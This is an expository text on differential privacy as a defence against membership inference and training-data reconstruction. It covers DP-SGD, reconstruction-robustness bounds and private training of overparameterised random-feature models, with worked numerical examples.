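Differential privacy limits how much any one training point can affect the result of training, so it protects against every attack, including future ones. A defence such as a secret shift of the data does not guarantee this.

A randomised training algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one point, and any set S of possible weights,

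P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means strong privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing one training point can make any outcome at most 2.72 times as likely. A membership test that wrongly flags 0.01% of points outside the training set can then correctly flag at most 0.027% of training points. The minimum-norm interpolator is deterministic and changes with its data, so it offers no differential privacy.

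The usual way to train privately is to modify gradient descent:

1. Compute the gradient for each training point and shrink it if it is longer than a limit C.
2. Average the gradients and take a step.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every weight.
4. Stop after a fixed number of steps, because each step reveals a little more.

For random-feature models, Liao, Needell and colleagues (2024) use a simpler method in *Differentially Private Random Feature Model*. They compute the minimum-norm weights as usual, then add noise to them once.

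The differential privacy guarantee covers one training point. If a person appears in ten photographs, the guarantee for all ten together has an ε ten times as large. Differential privacy also does not hide what the examples in a class have in common, so a private face recogniser may still reveal a prototype.

### What an attacker can recover from a private model

Balle and colleagues define reconstruction robustness as a limit on an informed attacker's chance of success. Training is (η, γ)-robust if no attacker can recover the missing point to within an error of η with a probability above γ. The limit depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. Let κ be the highest chance of success for someone who guesses without seeing the model. If training satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, then

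γ = κ · e^ε

The proof compares the real model with one trained on a fixed dummy record in place of the missing point. The second model contains no information about the missing point, so an attack on it succeeds with probability at most κ. Differential privacy ensures that the same attack is at most e^ε times as likely to succeed on the real model.

| What the attacker has to guess | κ | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 4 |
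|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 equally likely photographs | 0.1 | 0.27 | None (above 1) |
| A four-digit number plate, all equally likely | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

Even a very large ε gives protection if the attacker knows almost nothing about the missing input. Suppose the input is uniformly distributed in a ball of radius 1. A blind guess lands within 1/2 of it with probability at most (1/2)^d, so for d = 3,072 the bound on the attacker's success remains useful until ε approaches 2,129. Balle and colleagues prove more generally that ε protects the input as long as it grows more slowly than d.

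Experiments also suggest that stopping reconstruction takes much less noise than stopping membership inference. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, used the noisy gradients from every training step to attack models. The attack began to work well on MNIST at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and on CIFAR-10 between 1,000 and 10,000. But it used little prior knowledge, and real attackers may have more.

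Hayes and colleagues also proved a tighter bound, which uses the actual noise instead of ε. If every step uses all the training data, it is

γ = G(G⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ)

where G is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, T is the number of steps and σ is the noise level relative to C. With ten candidates, 100 steps and σ = 11, the limit is about 0.35. This corresponds roughly to ε = 4 with δ = 10⁻⁵, where κ · e^ε would be useless.

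The same ε can also give different levels of protection. At ε = 4, using about 1% of the data in each step lowered the upper bound on the attack success rate from about 0.35 to 0.20. The best attacks tested succeeded at rates of about 0.32 and 0.15, so the bounds are fairly tight.

In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) bound the average reconstruction error rather than the chance of success. They calculate L, the most information, in bits, that training can reveal about one record. For d-dimensional Gaussian inputs, every attack has a root-mean-square error of at least 2^(−L/d) times that of the best guess made without the model. If L is 1,000 and d is 3,072, the error can fall by at most 20%. Real photographs are more predictable than Gaussian noise, so they estimate the photographs' entropy from a sample. On all four image collections they tested, the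 bound remained informative for some values of ε above 10.

Bourne and Allison's limit on L depends on the noise and the sampling rate but not on p. In the storage argument, a larger model can store more data. Private training limits what each record can contribute, regardless of the model's capacity.

### Private training of random-feature models

Noise added to p weights has a length proportional to √p, so theorists expected private training to reduce accuracy more in larger models. In *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) proved that random-feature models can avoid this loss. They also worked on the reconstruction theorems.

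They compare the test error of private gradient descent with that of ordinary gradient descent. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the difference is at most of order

d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^(3/2))

The theorem requires n to be well above d and well below d^(3/2), and p to be at least of order n². Under these conditions all three terms tend to zero for a fixed ε, and p doesn't appear in any of them.

A rough calculation shows why p cancels. Feature vectors have length of about √p, so the clipping limit C is about √p too. Larger models also learn faster, so the total training time, meaning the step size times the number of steps, can be about d/p. One point can then move the weights by at most about

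C · (d/p)/n = d/(n√p)

The noise in each weight is about d/(nε√p). The model computes an output by multiplying its weights by a feature vector of length √p, so the noise causes an output error of about d/(nε).

For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ε = 1, that error is only 0.06. But to recover one photograph, an attacker must determine d numbers, and across d directions the noise is √d, or about 55, times as long as the photograph's entire contribution. Increasing p changes neither figure. The noise hides what a single image contributed, so the attack fails, but the predictions remain accurate because they depend on what many images have in common.

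In experiments with d = 100, n = 2,000 and ε = 4, the private model's test loss fell steadily as p grew and levelled off near the loss from ordinary training. Two-layer ReLU networks trained privately on MNIST also became more accurate with width before levelling off. The theorem is far from giving useful numbers at realistic sizes. For CIFAR-10, the third term alone is 0.54, and the first has a hidden factor of log⁵n, about 150,000.

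These results are consistent with the attacks on random-feature models, which rely on weights that are exactly a weighted sum of the training feature vectors. Private training adds noise to that sum. The theorems also cover different amounts of data. Iurada and colleagues assume that n is at most of order d, whereas Bombari and Mondelli need n to be much larger than d, because about d examples are enough to learn the task and the rest help to hide individuals. With 100 photographs, d/(nε) is 31 at ε = 1, so the noise would overwhelm labels of size 1.

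Differential privacy also limits accuracy in the tasks of Brown and colleagues, where an accurate model has to store thousands of bits about examples that are alone in their class. Under ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, a model can contain at most 1.44ε bits of information about each record on average. A private model therefore can't be close to optimal on these tasks unless ε is of order d.
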